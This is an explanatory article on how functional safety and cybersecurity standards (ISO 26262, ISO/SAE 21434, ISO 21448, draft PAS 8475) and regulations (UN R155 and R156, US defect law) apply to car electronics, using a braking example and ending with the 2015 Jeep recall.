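# Cybersecurity and functional safety in connected and automated vehicles

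## How computers control a car, and what safety and security mean there

Functional safety and cybersecurity are two branches of engineering that keep the electronics of a road vehicle from injuring people. Functional safety deals with harm from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming mistake, while cybersecurity deals with harm from deliberate interference. The two fields have drawn together because computers now take part in braking, steering and acceleration, which drivers once controlled only through cables, rods and hydraulic pipes, and because many cars now connect to the internet. Engineers call a car with an internet connection a connected vehicle, and a car that can do all the driving itself, at least some of the time, an automated vehicle.

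### Control units and the network between them

A car is controlled by computers called electronic control units (ECUs), each of which runs one function or a small group of functions. *A Survey of Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle Network* (2025) puts the number in a modern car at up to 100, while *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds. Many control things like doors and climate, but the ones that matter most here control the vehicle's motion. The brake control unit sets the pressure at each wheel, so it can stop a wheel from locking, correct a skid, or brake in an emergency before the driver does. The steering control unit runs an electric motor that adds to the driver's effort. In a steer-by-wire car, the motor supplies all the force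 that turns the road wheels, because no shaft connects them to the steering wheel. The control unit for the engine or electric motor sets how much torque reaches the road.

These units work together. To correct a skid, the brake unit needs the steering angle, and it may need the engine unit to cut torque. *CAN Disabler* (2026), a proposal for a hardware device that blocks unauthorised messages, lists joint control of the engine, steering and transmission as one use of the in-vehicle network.

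Most of that traffic travels over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), which became an ISO standard in 1993 and, as *Smart Car Privacy* (2025) notes, still joins most of a car's control units. The bus is a pair of wires that many units share. Each unit broadcasts short messages, with a label that identifies the message's content (wheel speed, for instance) and its priority. Every other unit receives the message and picks out what it needs. The original design has no field that proves who sent a message, so the receiving unit acts on any message that is well formed and carries the right label. Leaving out such a field was reasonable in a sealed car whose every control unit came from the manufacturer or its suppliers.

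Manufacturers usually split a car's network into several buses so that the radio and the brakes don't share one pair of wires. The buses meet at a gateway, a control unit that passes messages from one bus to another. A gateway can also block messages, which makes it useful for security. Not every car has one. *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* (2025) describes two arrangements. In one, the parts of the network meet at a central gateway, which also provides the diagnostic port, the socket through which a garage reads fault codes. In the other, the port connects directly to the in-vehicle network, so any device plugged into it can easily read the traffic.

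*From Code to Road* (2026) traces how the layout of a car's computers has changed. Carmakers first wired a few units directly to each other. Volkswagen, BMW and Audi then adopted a central gateway, and when it became a bottleneck, engineers proposed domain controllers, which group units by function. Volkswagen, Volvo and Renault have since worked on central computers. In the "zonal" layout that *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (2026) describes, each controller serves the devices in its part of the vehicle and passes data over fast Ethernet to a central computer. A headlamp and a wheel brake in the same corner may now share a controller, so security depends on software to keep them separate, as separate wires used to do.

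### Connections to the outside

The telematics unit connects the car to the manufacturer's servers over the mobile network. Wang and colleagues, who call it the T-Box, say it connects those servers, nearby phones and the CAN bus. Researchers have tended to overlook it. None of the 13 earlier papers the team used to compile a list of vulnerable places included it. The infotainment system, the touchscreen computer for music, maps and voice control, runs an operating system such as QNX or Android.

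When the owner presses "unlock" in the car's phone app, the phone sends the request to the manufacturer's servers. The servers check the account and pass the request over the mobile network to the telematics unit, which puts a message on the in-vehicle network for the unit that controls the doors. Of the 48 cars that Wang and colleagues opened to contestants in hacking competitions in China, 34 had such an app. The same servers deliver over-the-air updates, which change the car's software without a visit to a garage. Someone who gains control of the servers could therefore attack the car from a distance.

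Gateways and units with outside connections are larger systems than the rest, and *CAN Disabler* points out that their software is hard to make reliable.

### Safety and security on one brake system

Functional safety means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. Suppose a wheel-speed sensor breaks during braking and reports that its wheel has stopped. A badly designed anti-lock system would treat the wheel as locked and release its brake, whereas a functionally safe one would compare the reading with those from the other wheels and discard it. The main standard is ISO 26262. Its first part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the standard to hazards that arise when safety-related electronics malfunction. It excludes hazards such as fire and electric shock unless a malfunction directly causes them.

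Cybersecurity means protecting a vehicle's systems, data and functions against deliberate, unauthorised action. For the same brake system, this means that an attacker who has broken into the infotainment system cannot make the brake unit accept a braking command.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and engineers describe it at the level of the whole vehicle. Unintended full braking at motorway speed is a hazard whether or not a lorry is close behind. Either a broken sensor or a forged message can cause it, but the forged message is harder to describe in safety terms, because a brake unit that responds to it is working as designed. Whether anything has malfunctioned then depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

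A safe state is a condition to which a system moves after a fault so that no unreasonable risk remains. In the anti-lock function's safe state, the function is off, a warning lamp is lit, and the pedal still works the brakes through the hydraulics. The system has to reach its safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time between a fault and the dangerous event it would cause if nothing intervened.

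That safe state relies on a driver who presses the pedal. A vehicle with no driver must instead bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped condition, when it cannot continue its trip. For example, a driverless shuttle that loses one of its two brake circuits can pull over, stop on the remaining circuit and hold still. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets such a rule for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The car must go directly to the minimal risk condition on "recognised" misuse or damage, so an intrusion that it does not detect does not trigger the stop.

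### Who responds when something fails

Driver assistance and automated driving differ in who is driving, and so in who has to handle a failure. SAE International, an engineers' association, defines the usual scale in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026). At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both, while the driver supervises continually and steps in when needed. If the brakes malfunction, the driver is responsible for responding, even if they have stopped paying attention. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task, though at Levels 3 and 4 it does so only under defined conditions. Level 3 still needs a human to take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction because, as an earlier edition explained, a system that can do all the ordinary driving may be unable to handle every failure (SAE International,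 2016). At Levels 4 and 5 the system has to bring the car to a minimal risk condition without human help. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 4 in a car park. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it intervenes only for a moment.

China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of new vehicles in China already have driver assistance. A driver using assistance who feels the car brake for no reason can try to correct it. In a Level 4 car there may be nobody in the front seat, which is why Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, wants regulators to evaluate an engaged system as a driver. Level 3 looks like a difficult case for security because a forged command may produce neither an alert nor a malfunction evident to a person who was reading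 a book a second earlier.

### From a security failure to an injury

A security failure leads to physical injury in five steps: entry, movement through the car's internal network, a false or blocked control command, hazardous motion, and harm. In 2015, two researchers reached the fourth step, hazardous motion, by attacking a Jeep over the mobile network.

Entry means gaining control of something connected to the outside, such as a manufacturer's server, the telematics unit or a device in the diagnostic port. Security engineers do almost all the defensive work at this stage, using login checks, signed software and prompt fixes. An attacker who gets no further may still read the owner's data or track the car, which is serious but does not affect how the car moves.

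Movement through the network takes an attacker from an initial foothold to the bus that carries brake messages. Preventing this is also a matter of security, and the gateway is the attacker's main obstacle. The difficulty depends on the network's layout. In a car with no gateway, a device plugged into the diagnostic port is already on the in-vehicle network.

Both safety and security engineers work on the control command. The brake unit may receive a command that no legitimate unit issued, or fail to receive one that a legitimate unit did issue. Security engineers can add a message authentication code, a short value computed with a secret key, which shows that the message came from a key holder and that nobody has altered it. Safety engineers program control units to check that messages arrive on time and have plausible values. These checks are good at catching a blocked command, because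 a message blocked by an attacker looks much like one lost because of a broken wire, but a false command with a plausible value can pass them. A defective unit can also send a wrong command without any attacker, which is why safety engineers start at this point in the chain and seldom look further back.

Hazardous motion means that the car brakes, swerves or accelerates when it should not, or fails to do so when it should. Safety engineering provides most of the protection against it, through measures such as safe states, a second brake circuit, and limits on what a function may do, such as a cap on steering torque so that the driver can overpower it. These measures work whatever the cause, provided the attacker does not also control the unit that enforces them.

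Whether a malfunction causes harm depends on the speed, the traffic and the driver's chance to correct the car. Safety engineers weigh these factors in advance in the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), their procedure for rating dangerous malfunctions. Seat belts and crumple zones also limit injuries, but they belong to neither functional safety nor cybersecurity.

Some attackers can deceive a camera or radar from the roadside, without entering the vehicle's network or moving through it. The automated vehicle then issues the wrong command itself, and every message on the bus is genuine.

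### Accidents and opponents

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It covers random hardware failures and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in areas such as design or production. Because neither kind is intentional, engineers can reason partly from how often failures happen. A hardware part has a failure rate, two independent parts rarely fail at the same moment, and a long service record can count as evidence under the standard's "proven in use" argument.

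This reasoning fails when someone is attacking the system. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and moves to a safe state if they differ by 5 °C or more. The system remains in danger if both sensors fail but their readings differ by less than 5 °C. Safety engineers treat that as an unlikely event, or look for a shared cause and design it out, but an attacker who can set both readings would obviously choose to create it. Ten years on the road without an incident are also weak evidence that a car is secure, because one newly discovered flaw can expose every car with the same software at once. Security engineers therefore rate how feasible an attack is, in a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), and they expect the rating to go out of date.

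Safety and security engineers had little reason to work together while cars had no outside connections. The first edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, appeared in 2011. The second edition added references to cybersecurity in 2018, and a separate cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, ISO/SAE 21434, followed in 2021.

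## How the safety and security standards are meant to fit together

No single standard covers everything that can make a car behave dangerously. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO/SAE 21434 covers malicious action. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024) places ISO 21448 alongside them, for cases in which the car does what its designers intended and the result is still unsafe. This division gives each engineering team a clear subject, but all three standards can apply to the brakes. For example, a fault, an attacker or a misinterpreted camera image could each cause unintended full braking on a motorway.

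### How ISO 26262 rates a malfunction

Safety engineers begin by defining the item, the system or group of systems that carries out a function of the whole vehicle, such as braking. The definition records the function, its boundary and the other systems it depends on. This was fairly easy when the brakes had their own control unit. Now that manufacturers are moving many functions onto zonal controllers and central computers, Ward asks what counts as the item. The answer affects how much software the safety team has to examine.

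The HARA comes next, in the concept phase, before anyone designs hardware or software. The 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* describes it. The team lists the ways the function could malfunction, such as the brakes coming on too hard, too weakly, on one side only, or when nobody asked for them. It then pairs each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could happen. Each pair is called a hazardous event, for example unintended full braking on a motorway with a lorry close behind. The team rates each hazardous event in three ways.

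- Severity (S0 to S3) is how badly people could be hurt. S1 means light or moderate injuries, S2 means severe injuries that the victim will probably survive, and S3 means injuries that the victim may not survive.
- Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the vehicle is in that situation. The standard's guidance puts E2 at less than 1 percent of operating time, E3 at 1 to 10 percent and E4 at more than 10 percent. E1 is for situations that most drivers meet less than once a year.
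- Controllability (C0 to C3) is whether the driver, or someone else on the road, could still prevent the harm. At C1 at least 99 percent of people could, at C2 at least 90 percent, and at C3 fewer than that.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. Adding the three digits gives the same result: 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the strictest. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL and the company's normal quality management is enough.

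For unintended full braking, a team might reach ratings like these:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed, lorry close behind | S3 | E3 | C3 | ASIL C |
| Town street, car following at a normal distance | S1 | E4 | C2 | ASIL A |
| Car park, walking pace | S0 | E4 | C1 | No ASIL |

In the first row, the driver of the braking car can do almost nothing, and the lorry driver has too little time to stop. The exposure rating is the most open to argument. A team that thought cars spend more than a tenth of their time with a vehicle that close behind would choose E4, which would raise the result to ASIL D. Two manufacturers can therefore assign different ASILs to the same malfunction without either making a mistake.

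The team writes a safety goal for each hazardous event with an ASIL. Similar events can share one goal, which then takes the highest of their ratings. Here the goal might be that the braking system must not apply full braking unless requested, with a rating of ASIL C. The team also specifies a safe state and a fault-tolerant time interval. It then breaks the goal down into requirements for particular hardware and software, and each requirement inherits the ASIL.

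In the HARA, the team assumes that the malfunction has happened and assesses what would follow, without estimating how likely the malfunction is. The ASIL then determines how much effort must go into making the malfunction rare. It guides which review and test methods engineers should use on the software. For hardware, it also sets a target for random failures that would violate the safety goal: fewer than one in ten million operating hours at ASIL C and fewer than one in a hundred million at ASIL D.

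### How ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack

Security engineers work on the same item as safety engineers. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), uses ISO 26262's definition of "item" with small changes. The standard applies to cars in series production, not prototypes. It also excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers, although a team may take them into account. That exclusion matters because those servers can unlock doors and deliver software updates.

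The TARA starts from assets, whereas the HARA starts from malfunctions. An asset is anything of value with a cybersecurity property worth protecting, usually confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the braking example, one asset is the braking request that the driver-assistance unit sends to the brake unit. Its most important property is integrity, meaning that nobody has forged or altered it.

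The team then describes a damage scenario, an adverse consequence that involves the vehicle and affects a road user. For the brake request, the damage scenario is that the car brakes fully on the motorway and a lorry hits it. "Road user" includes the vehicle's owner, so the theft of an empty parked car is also a damage scenario, although it would never appear in a HARA. The threat scenario is the cause of the damage scenario. In the braking example, someone forges the brake request.

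The team rates the safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately as severe, major, moderate or negligible. The forged brake request would be severe for safety because people could die. The team might rate it major operationally, because the owner can no longer rely on an important function, and moderate financially. It is negligible for privacy because nobody learns anything about the owner.

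The two procedures share a scale for rating safety impact. LDRA, a company that sells software-testing tools, points out that the safety impact ratings come from the definitions in ISO 26262. In the cybersecurity standard's example, severe corresponds to S3, major to S2, moderate to S1 and negligible to S0.

Next, the team works out the attack paths, meaning the sequences of deliberate actions that would bring about the threat scenario, and rates the feasibility of each as high, medium, low or very low. The standard does not require a particular rating method. One method described in its annex assigns points for five kinds of effort an attacker would need, with more points for a harder attack. For example, a remote attack on the brake request might take up to a month (4 points) and require an expert (6), some restricted design information (3) and specialised equipment (4), with only minor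 limits on the opportunity to attack (1). The total is 18, which is within the annex's range of 14 to 19 for medium feasibility.

The other methods in the annex can give a different rating. The simplest considers only how close the attacker has to be, and rates any attack over a network as high. The same path is therefore rated medium or high depending on which method the company chose, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

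Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The annex includes an example matrix in which a severe impact and medium feasibility give 4, but companies may use their own matrix or formula. With a value of 4, the team would probably decide to reduce the risk. It would write a cybersecurity goal, such as protecting the integrity of brake requests against forgery, and derive requirements from it. If the resulting controls meant that an attack would take several experts more than six months, the feasibility would become very low and the risk value would fall to 2, the lowest the example matrix gives for a severe impact.

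Reducing the risk is one of four options. The team can also avoid it by removing the feature. It can share the risk, for example with an insurer, or retain it, as long as it records a cybersecurity claim that justifies the decision. ISO 26262 has no equivalent of retaining a risk, because every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal.

The two procedures also measure different likelihoods. The HARA assumes the malfunction happens and rates how often the dangerous situation occurs. The TARA rates how easily an attacker could cause the malfunction, and its example scale for safety impact leaves out exposure and controllability. If a malfunction could kill someone only in a situation that most drivers meet less than once a year, and nine in ten drivers could still avoid the crash, ISO 26262 would rate it S3, E1 and C2. These add up to 6, which needs no ASIL. The security team would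 still rate the impact as severe, which seems right, since an attacker can wait for the rare situation. A security team that looked for possible targets only among the safety team's ASIL-rated events would miss this one.

### Where the two texts refer to each other

The standards have few formal links. ISO 26262 requires effective communication channels between functional safety and related disciplines, such as cybersecurity. In *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ward (2019) remarked that this requirement is oddly placed among those for a safety culture. The requirement falls on the organisation, so the standard's hazard analysis procedure has no step at which the safety team must consult the security team.

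ISO/SAE 21434 has a matching duty for companies to identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity, including functional safety, and set up channels between them. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024) describe both duties in *TOMSAC*, which proposes a method for handling trade-offs between safety and security. They also find that the two standards closely resemble each other, with similar life-cycle phases and a similar approach to managing risk. The safety and security teams can therefore hold their reviews at the same points in a project.

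The third link is the severity scale. ISO/SAE 21434 lists only one normative reference, Part 3 of ISO 26262, which covers the HARA. Some of Part 3's content therefore counts as a requirement of the cybersecurity standard, and a security team has to know the safety team's severity classes. ISO 26262 has no normative reference to ISO/SAE 21434, so a safety team can finish its HARA without consulting a TARA.

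Everything more specific is guidance. ISO 26262 has an annex on possible interactions between functional safety and cybersecurity, but it is "informative", so a company can ignore it and still conform to the standard. According to Ward, the annex is written from a safety engineer's point of view and covers, at a high level, management, the concept phase, development, and the period after production starts. The part of the standard on software also mentions aligning the two development processes. ISO/SAE 21434 makes it easier to tell what is binding, because each provision has a code that marks it as a requirement, a recommendation or a permission.

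In 2016 SAE International published SAE J3061, a cybersecurity guidebook for vehicles. Ward wrote in September 2019 that it had detailed examples of how a safety process and a security process interact, and that the draft of ISO/SAE 21434 did not yet include equivalent information. Two years later the finished standard cancelled and replaced J3061, with what its foreword calls a "complete rework of contents and structure". Its annexes cover matters such as security culture, supplier contracts, and the rating of impact and feasibility, with a headlamp system as the worked example, but none is about working with a safety team. An engineer who wants to see how the two processes interact may therefore find J3061 more useful than ISO/SAE 21434.

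In 2018, Britain's standards body, BSI, published a code of practice, PAS 11281. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, it covers security risks that might compromise safety in connected vehicles and the systems around them. Its recommendations supplement the two standards without changing what they require.

Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who took part in the same discussion as Ward, was responding to a summary of ISO 26262 and did not have a copy of the standard. Thomas argued that if the standard only obliges developers to "consider" security, they and their assessors have to look elsewhere for an approved way of doing so. Thomas also argued that where a safety requirement calls for evidence that unsafe failure is extremely unlikely, an honest treatment of attackers would rule out most off-the-shelf components and most companies' current development practices. ISO/SAE 21434 has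 since partly answered the first complaint by giving companies a recognised procedure for security. The second complaint stands because it does not connect a feasibility rating to the level of evidence that an ASIL requires.

Neither standard has a rule for which requirement takes priority when safety and security requirements conflict. Ward's 2024 presentation includes this in its list of open questions, under how engineers should manage "dependencies, synergies and even conflicts" between the standards. The standards also leave companies to decide how often the teams should talk, what they must exchange and who makes the final decision. In the braking example, the HARA produces ASIL C and the TARA produces a risk value of 4. No formula combines the two ratings, and the standards don't help a project manager with money for one more round of testing choose between them.

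If engineers add code to the brake unit to check message authentication codes, that code runs on the same computer as software with an ASIL C requirement. ISO 26262 then requires them either to develop the security code to ASIL C as well or to show that it cannot disturb the braking software, for example by using up its memory or processing time. The standard calls the second condition freedom from interference. Freedom from interference concerns the harm that defective security code could do to braking, not whether the code will stop an attacker.

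### When nothing is broken: ISO 21448 and ISO/TS 5083

A car can also brake for no good reason when all its parts are working, for instance if a camera mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this kind of danger. The entry for its second edition, now in preparation, in ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue* defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". These arise when the designers specify the function badly, or when its sensors and software do not perform well enough for the situation.

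The current edition, from 2022, covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, such as a driver looking away because they trust an assistance feature too much. It excludes cybersecurity threats. It also excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it treats as feature abuse.

The standards divide responsibility awkwardly when someone at the roadside deliberately shows the camera an image that it mistakes for an obstacle. ISO 26262 does not apply because nothing in the car has malfunctioned, and ISO 21448 does not apply because the act is deliberate. ISO/SAE 21434 does apply, since its definition of an attack, a set of deliberate actions that realises a threat scenario, is broad enough to include this one. But the obvious remedies, a better camera system or a cross-check with radar, are the SOTIF engineers' responsibility. The security team would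 be responsible for the risk while another team controlled most of the means of reducing it, so they would depend entirely on the communication channels between them.

ISO/TS 5083, published in May 2025, is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It covers the safety of automated driving systems, including their design, verification and validation. It replaced a 2020 technical report whose title included "safety and cybersecurity". The new title mentions only safety, but the specification still addresses attacks. PlaxidityX's *New ISO/TS 5083 Safety Standard Highlights Linkage between Cybersecurity and Functional Safety* reports that it requires a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) to support safety arguments. PlaxidityX sells a product that automates TARAs, so it has a reason to put this strongly. If its reading is right, the specification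 links safety and security more tightly than the older standards do. The safety argument for an automated vehicle would be incomplete without an analysis of attacks, whereas ISO 26262 requires the safety and security teams only to communicate.

### Why an ASIL cannot be converted into a security level

Safety engineers use a single letter to tell a supplier how strictly to work, and security engineers have wanted something similar. A joint working group of ISO and SAE International began drafting one in November 2022, in ISO/SAE PAS 8475. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a temporary ISO document that is valid for three years and that the committee can extend once for three more (Paul Wooderson, *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, 2025). The draft contains two separate ratings.

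The first is the cybersecurity assurance level (CAL), which sets how rigorously engineers do security work and is already outlined in an annex to ISO/SAE 21434. The team assigns a CAL to each cybersecurity goal according to the severity of the impact and the attack vector, meaning whether the attacker needs to touch the car, be near it or only have a network connection. The requirements that follow from the goal inherit its level, and if a control unit has requirements at several levels, engineers develop it to the highest. In these respects a CAL is much like an ASIL, but companies have to meet the requirements of ISO/SAE 21434 whatever the CAL. The level determines only how broadly and deeply they apply methods such as penetration testing and code analysis.

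Suzanne Lightman, a co-chair of the project group, describes the draft in *Overview of PAS 8475*. It has three levels (basic, intermediate and advanced), whereas the 2021 annex had four. The group bases the CAL on stable factors and deliberately leaves out the risk value, because risk can change over time. This is sensible, because if somebody published a working tool for the attack on the brake request, the attack's feasibility could rise from medium to high in a day, and a supplier cannot redo three years of development work in response.

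The second rating, targeted attack feasibility (TAF), is how hard an attack should be once the controls are in place. In Lightman's example, a customer is designing an item in which a secure gateway protects a component, and orders the component from a supplier. The customer specifies TAF 1 for the component's communication path, meaning that the supplier's measures must bring the feasibility of an attack down to medium. The customer doesn't have to reveal the architecture of the whole item, and the supplier can choose its own controls. TAF appears only in an informative annex of the draft.

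A table that matched ASIL D to the highest CAL, and so on downwards, would give wrong answers. Exposure and controllability help determine the ASIL but not the CAL, and the attack vector helps determine the CAL but not the ASIL. In the brake request example, if an attacker can forge the request over the mobile network, the CAL is the highest available. If the manufacturer redesigns the car so that forging the request requires physical access, the CAL drops, but the ASIL stays at C because the lorry is still just as close behind. A server connection that exposes the owner's movements can have a high CAL because of its effect on privacy, and no ASIL.

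The ratings also set different requirements for engineers. For hardware, an ASIL covers both how carefully people must work and how rarely the result may fail, and engineers can calculate the failure rate from component data. The draft PAS splits these two requirements between CAL and TAF because security has no equivalent of the failure rate. The nearest substitute is a judgement of how much effort an attack would take, and careful development does not guarantee a particular result. Engineers could follow every step at the advanced level and still deliver a control that a new attack technique defeats the following year.

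The two scales come closest to each other in the rules on who checks the work. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, sets the existing rules for functional safety assessments beside a proposal for cybersecurity assessments:

| Rating | Is an assessment needed? | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL A | No | Not applicable |
| ASIL B | Recommended | Anyone who did not produce the work |
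| ASIL C | Yes | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| ASIL D | Yes | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority |
| CAL 1 | No | Not applicable |
| CAL 2 | Yes | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| CAL 3 | Yes | Someone independent of the department in management, resources and release authority |

The assessor independence rules for CAL 2 and CAL 3 match those for ASIL C and ASIL D, so one assessor could be independent enough for both the security and safety assessments, and the two could share people and meetings. The ratings aren't equivalent, though, since a brake unit may need the strictest safety assessment and only a moderate security one.

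Wooderson acknowledges that a single definition of each CAL is hard to write, because ISO/SAE 21434 applies to everyone from the carmaker to the chip designer, and formal proofs that suit a chip make no sense for a whole car. One suggestion is to have a separate profile for each tier of the supply chain. Another question is whether to connect CALs to independent laboratory evaluation, which is already normal for smartcards. John Krzeszewski (2024), in *Updates on Activities and Potential Future Developments in ISO/SAE 21434*, reports that an earlier project to apply Common Criteria, the main international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, to vehicles disbanded because ISO and its sister body, the IEC, disagreed about its scope.

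### What has been published and what is still in draft

PAS 8475 is late. In December 2025 Wooderson expected it in the first quarter of 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026), an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, still lists a draft dated July 2026. In late November 2026 BSI's *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, the British committee's work list, showed the document at the approval stage, the last before publication. Until it appears, a customer who asks a supplier for a particular CAL can refer only to the 2021 annex or an unpublished draft. The working group's other project, ISO/SAE TR 8477, on how to verify and validate cybersecurity, was published on 25 November 2026. It is a technical report, so it gives advice but sets no requirements.

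The first edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still in force, and ISO describes it as complementary to ISO 26262. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), Krzeszewski, who co-convenes the working group, expected development of the second edition to begin in 2026, after delays caused by the two side projects, and to take more than three years. The scope and structure will stay the same, servers and other external systems will remain out of scope, and the group plans to merge the guidance on verification into the main text. Krzeszewski's list of major themes includes more TARA examples, especially for suppliers who know only part of a vehicle's design, but does not include conflicts with functional safety.

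The third edition of ISO 26262 is further along. In January 2024 Ward thought it would probably appear in the last quarter of 2027. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), national standards bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the draft of that part on 14 October 2026, so voting should close in early January 2027. BSI opened Parts 7 and 9 to public comment on the same day. Part 2, which contains the requirement for communication channels, is also under revision, according to DIN.

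The draft of the new edition of ISO 26262 still covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, with a note that other safety standards can complement the series. The new edition will exempt systems already in production or development when it comes out, unless the manufacturer later alters them. For many years, therefore, most cars on the road will have brakes designed to the 2011 or 2018 edition.

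## What the law requires, and when a security flaw counts as a safety defect

ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434 are voluntary. A supplier that ignores them may lose customers but breaks no law. Governments set the binding rules, using one of two approaches. In the European Union, Britain and Japan, an authority must approve a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell it, and that approval now covers cybersecurity. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. No federal safety standard sets a minimum for cybersecurity, and the government acts when a vehicle turns out to have a dangerous defect.

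### What a manufacturer must show under UN Regulation 155

The approval rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Countries that apply one of its regulations accept each other's approvals under it, so a manufacturer needs approval for a car from only one authority. The cybersecurity regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), has been in force since January 2021, and its current wording has applied since January 2025.

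The authority first assesses the manufacturer, which has to show that it has a cybersecurity management system, meaning working processes for finding and treating risks, testing vehicles, managing suppliers and watching for new attacks. These processes must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until no vehicle of the type is still in use. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. It can check the manufacturer again at any time and withdraw the certificate.

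The manufacturer must then get approval for each vehicle type, meaning vehicles that share a designation and the essentials of their electronic layout and outside connections. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment of the type, protect it against the risks it finds, and test the protections. An annex lists threats that the assessment must consider, such as devices plugged into the diagnostic port and dishonest staff with access to the manufacturer's servers. The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample of the protections and concentrates on the risks the manufacturer rated as high. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped a listed threat or did too little testing. After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work.

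The regulation's list of threats begins with the manufacturer's servers, which ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. A vehicle "shall" verify the authenticity of messages it receives from outside, but under the annex, manufacturers need only consider measures to detect malicious messages on the CAN bus. A car whose brake messages carry no proof of origin can therefore receive approval if the manufacturer justifies its other protections.

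The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a vehicle-security company, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026. Some cars now on sale were approved under a less strict requirement. For types approved before July 2024, a manufacturer that could not have followed a certified system during development had to show only that it had "adequately considered" cybersecurity. Motorcycles and other light vehicles have the same concession until July 2029.

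### Software updates, and the missing joint assessment

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies the same two stages, company and then vehicle type, to software updates. It also came into force in January 2021. The manufacturer must protect each update against tampering and work out whether it affects any system that already has an approval, or any other system needed for safe operation. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle must go back to the previous version or enter a safe state. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest standard to this regulation and ISO/SAE 21434 as a close match for Regulation 155.

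Neither regulation requires manufacturers to assess safety and security together. Regulation 155 lists an effect on the vehicle's safe operation first among the possible impacts of an attack, so a manufacturer can't ignore crashes. But it mentions ISO 26262 only in a footnote, as an example of what an authority's assessors should know. Other UN regulations, with their own annexes on complex electronic controls, cover the safety of electronic brakes and steering. A brake unit therefore goes through separate security and safety approvals, and no clause requires anyone to compare the two files. Regulation 156 comes closer to requiring a joint assessment, because a single management system has to deal with both tampering and effects on safe operation.

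### The United States: guidance and defect law

The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets binding standards for things like brakes and lights, but for cybersecurity it has only published advice. The current edition, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), consists of numbered recommendations and takes ISO/SAE 21434 into account. In its notice announcing the document, NHTSA said that it supports "industry-led efforts" and is not a regulation.

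NHTSA's real power comes from defect law. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and the owners, and fix the vehicles free of charge. The statute defines motor vehicle safety as protection against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. The definition doesn't distinguish between accidents set off by a broken sensor and those set off by an intruder. Accordingly, the 2022 guidance states that manufacturers already have a legal duty to design vehicles free of unreasonable safety risks, including those from security vulnerabilities.

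This gives US law a single test for both kinds of danger, which the European rules lack. The test is close to ISO 26262's definition of functional safety. However, US law does not require anyone to look for vulnerabilities before a car goes on sale.

### The Fiat Chrysler recall of 2015

The test case came in July 2015, after the two researchers mentioned earlier had taken control of a Jeep over the mobile network. They gave NHTSA their report on 20 July, and three days later Fiat Chrysler's American company, FCA US, notified the agency of a safety recall of about 1.4 million vehicles from model years 2013 to 2015. The recall covered vehicles with certain models of touchscreen radio, including Jeep Cherokees, Ram pickups and Dodge Challengers. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015) describes the defect as a set of software vulnerabilities that could give outsiders access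 to "some networked vehicle control systems".

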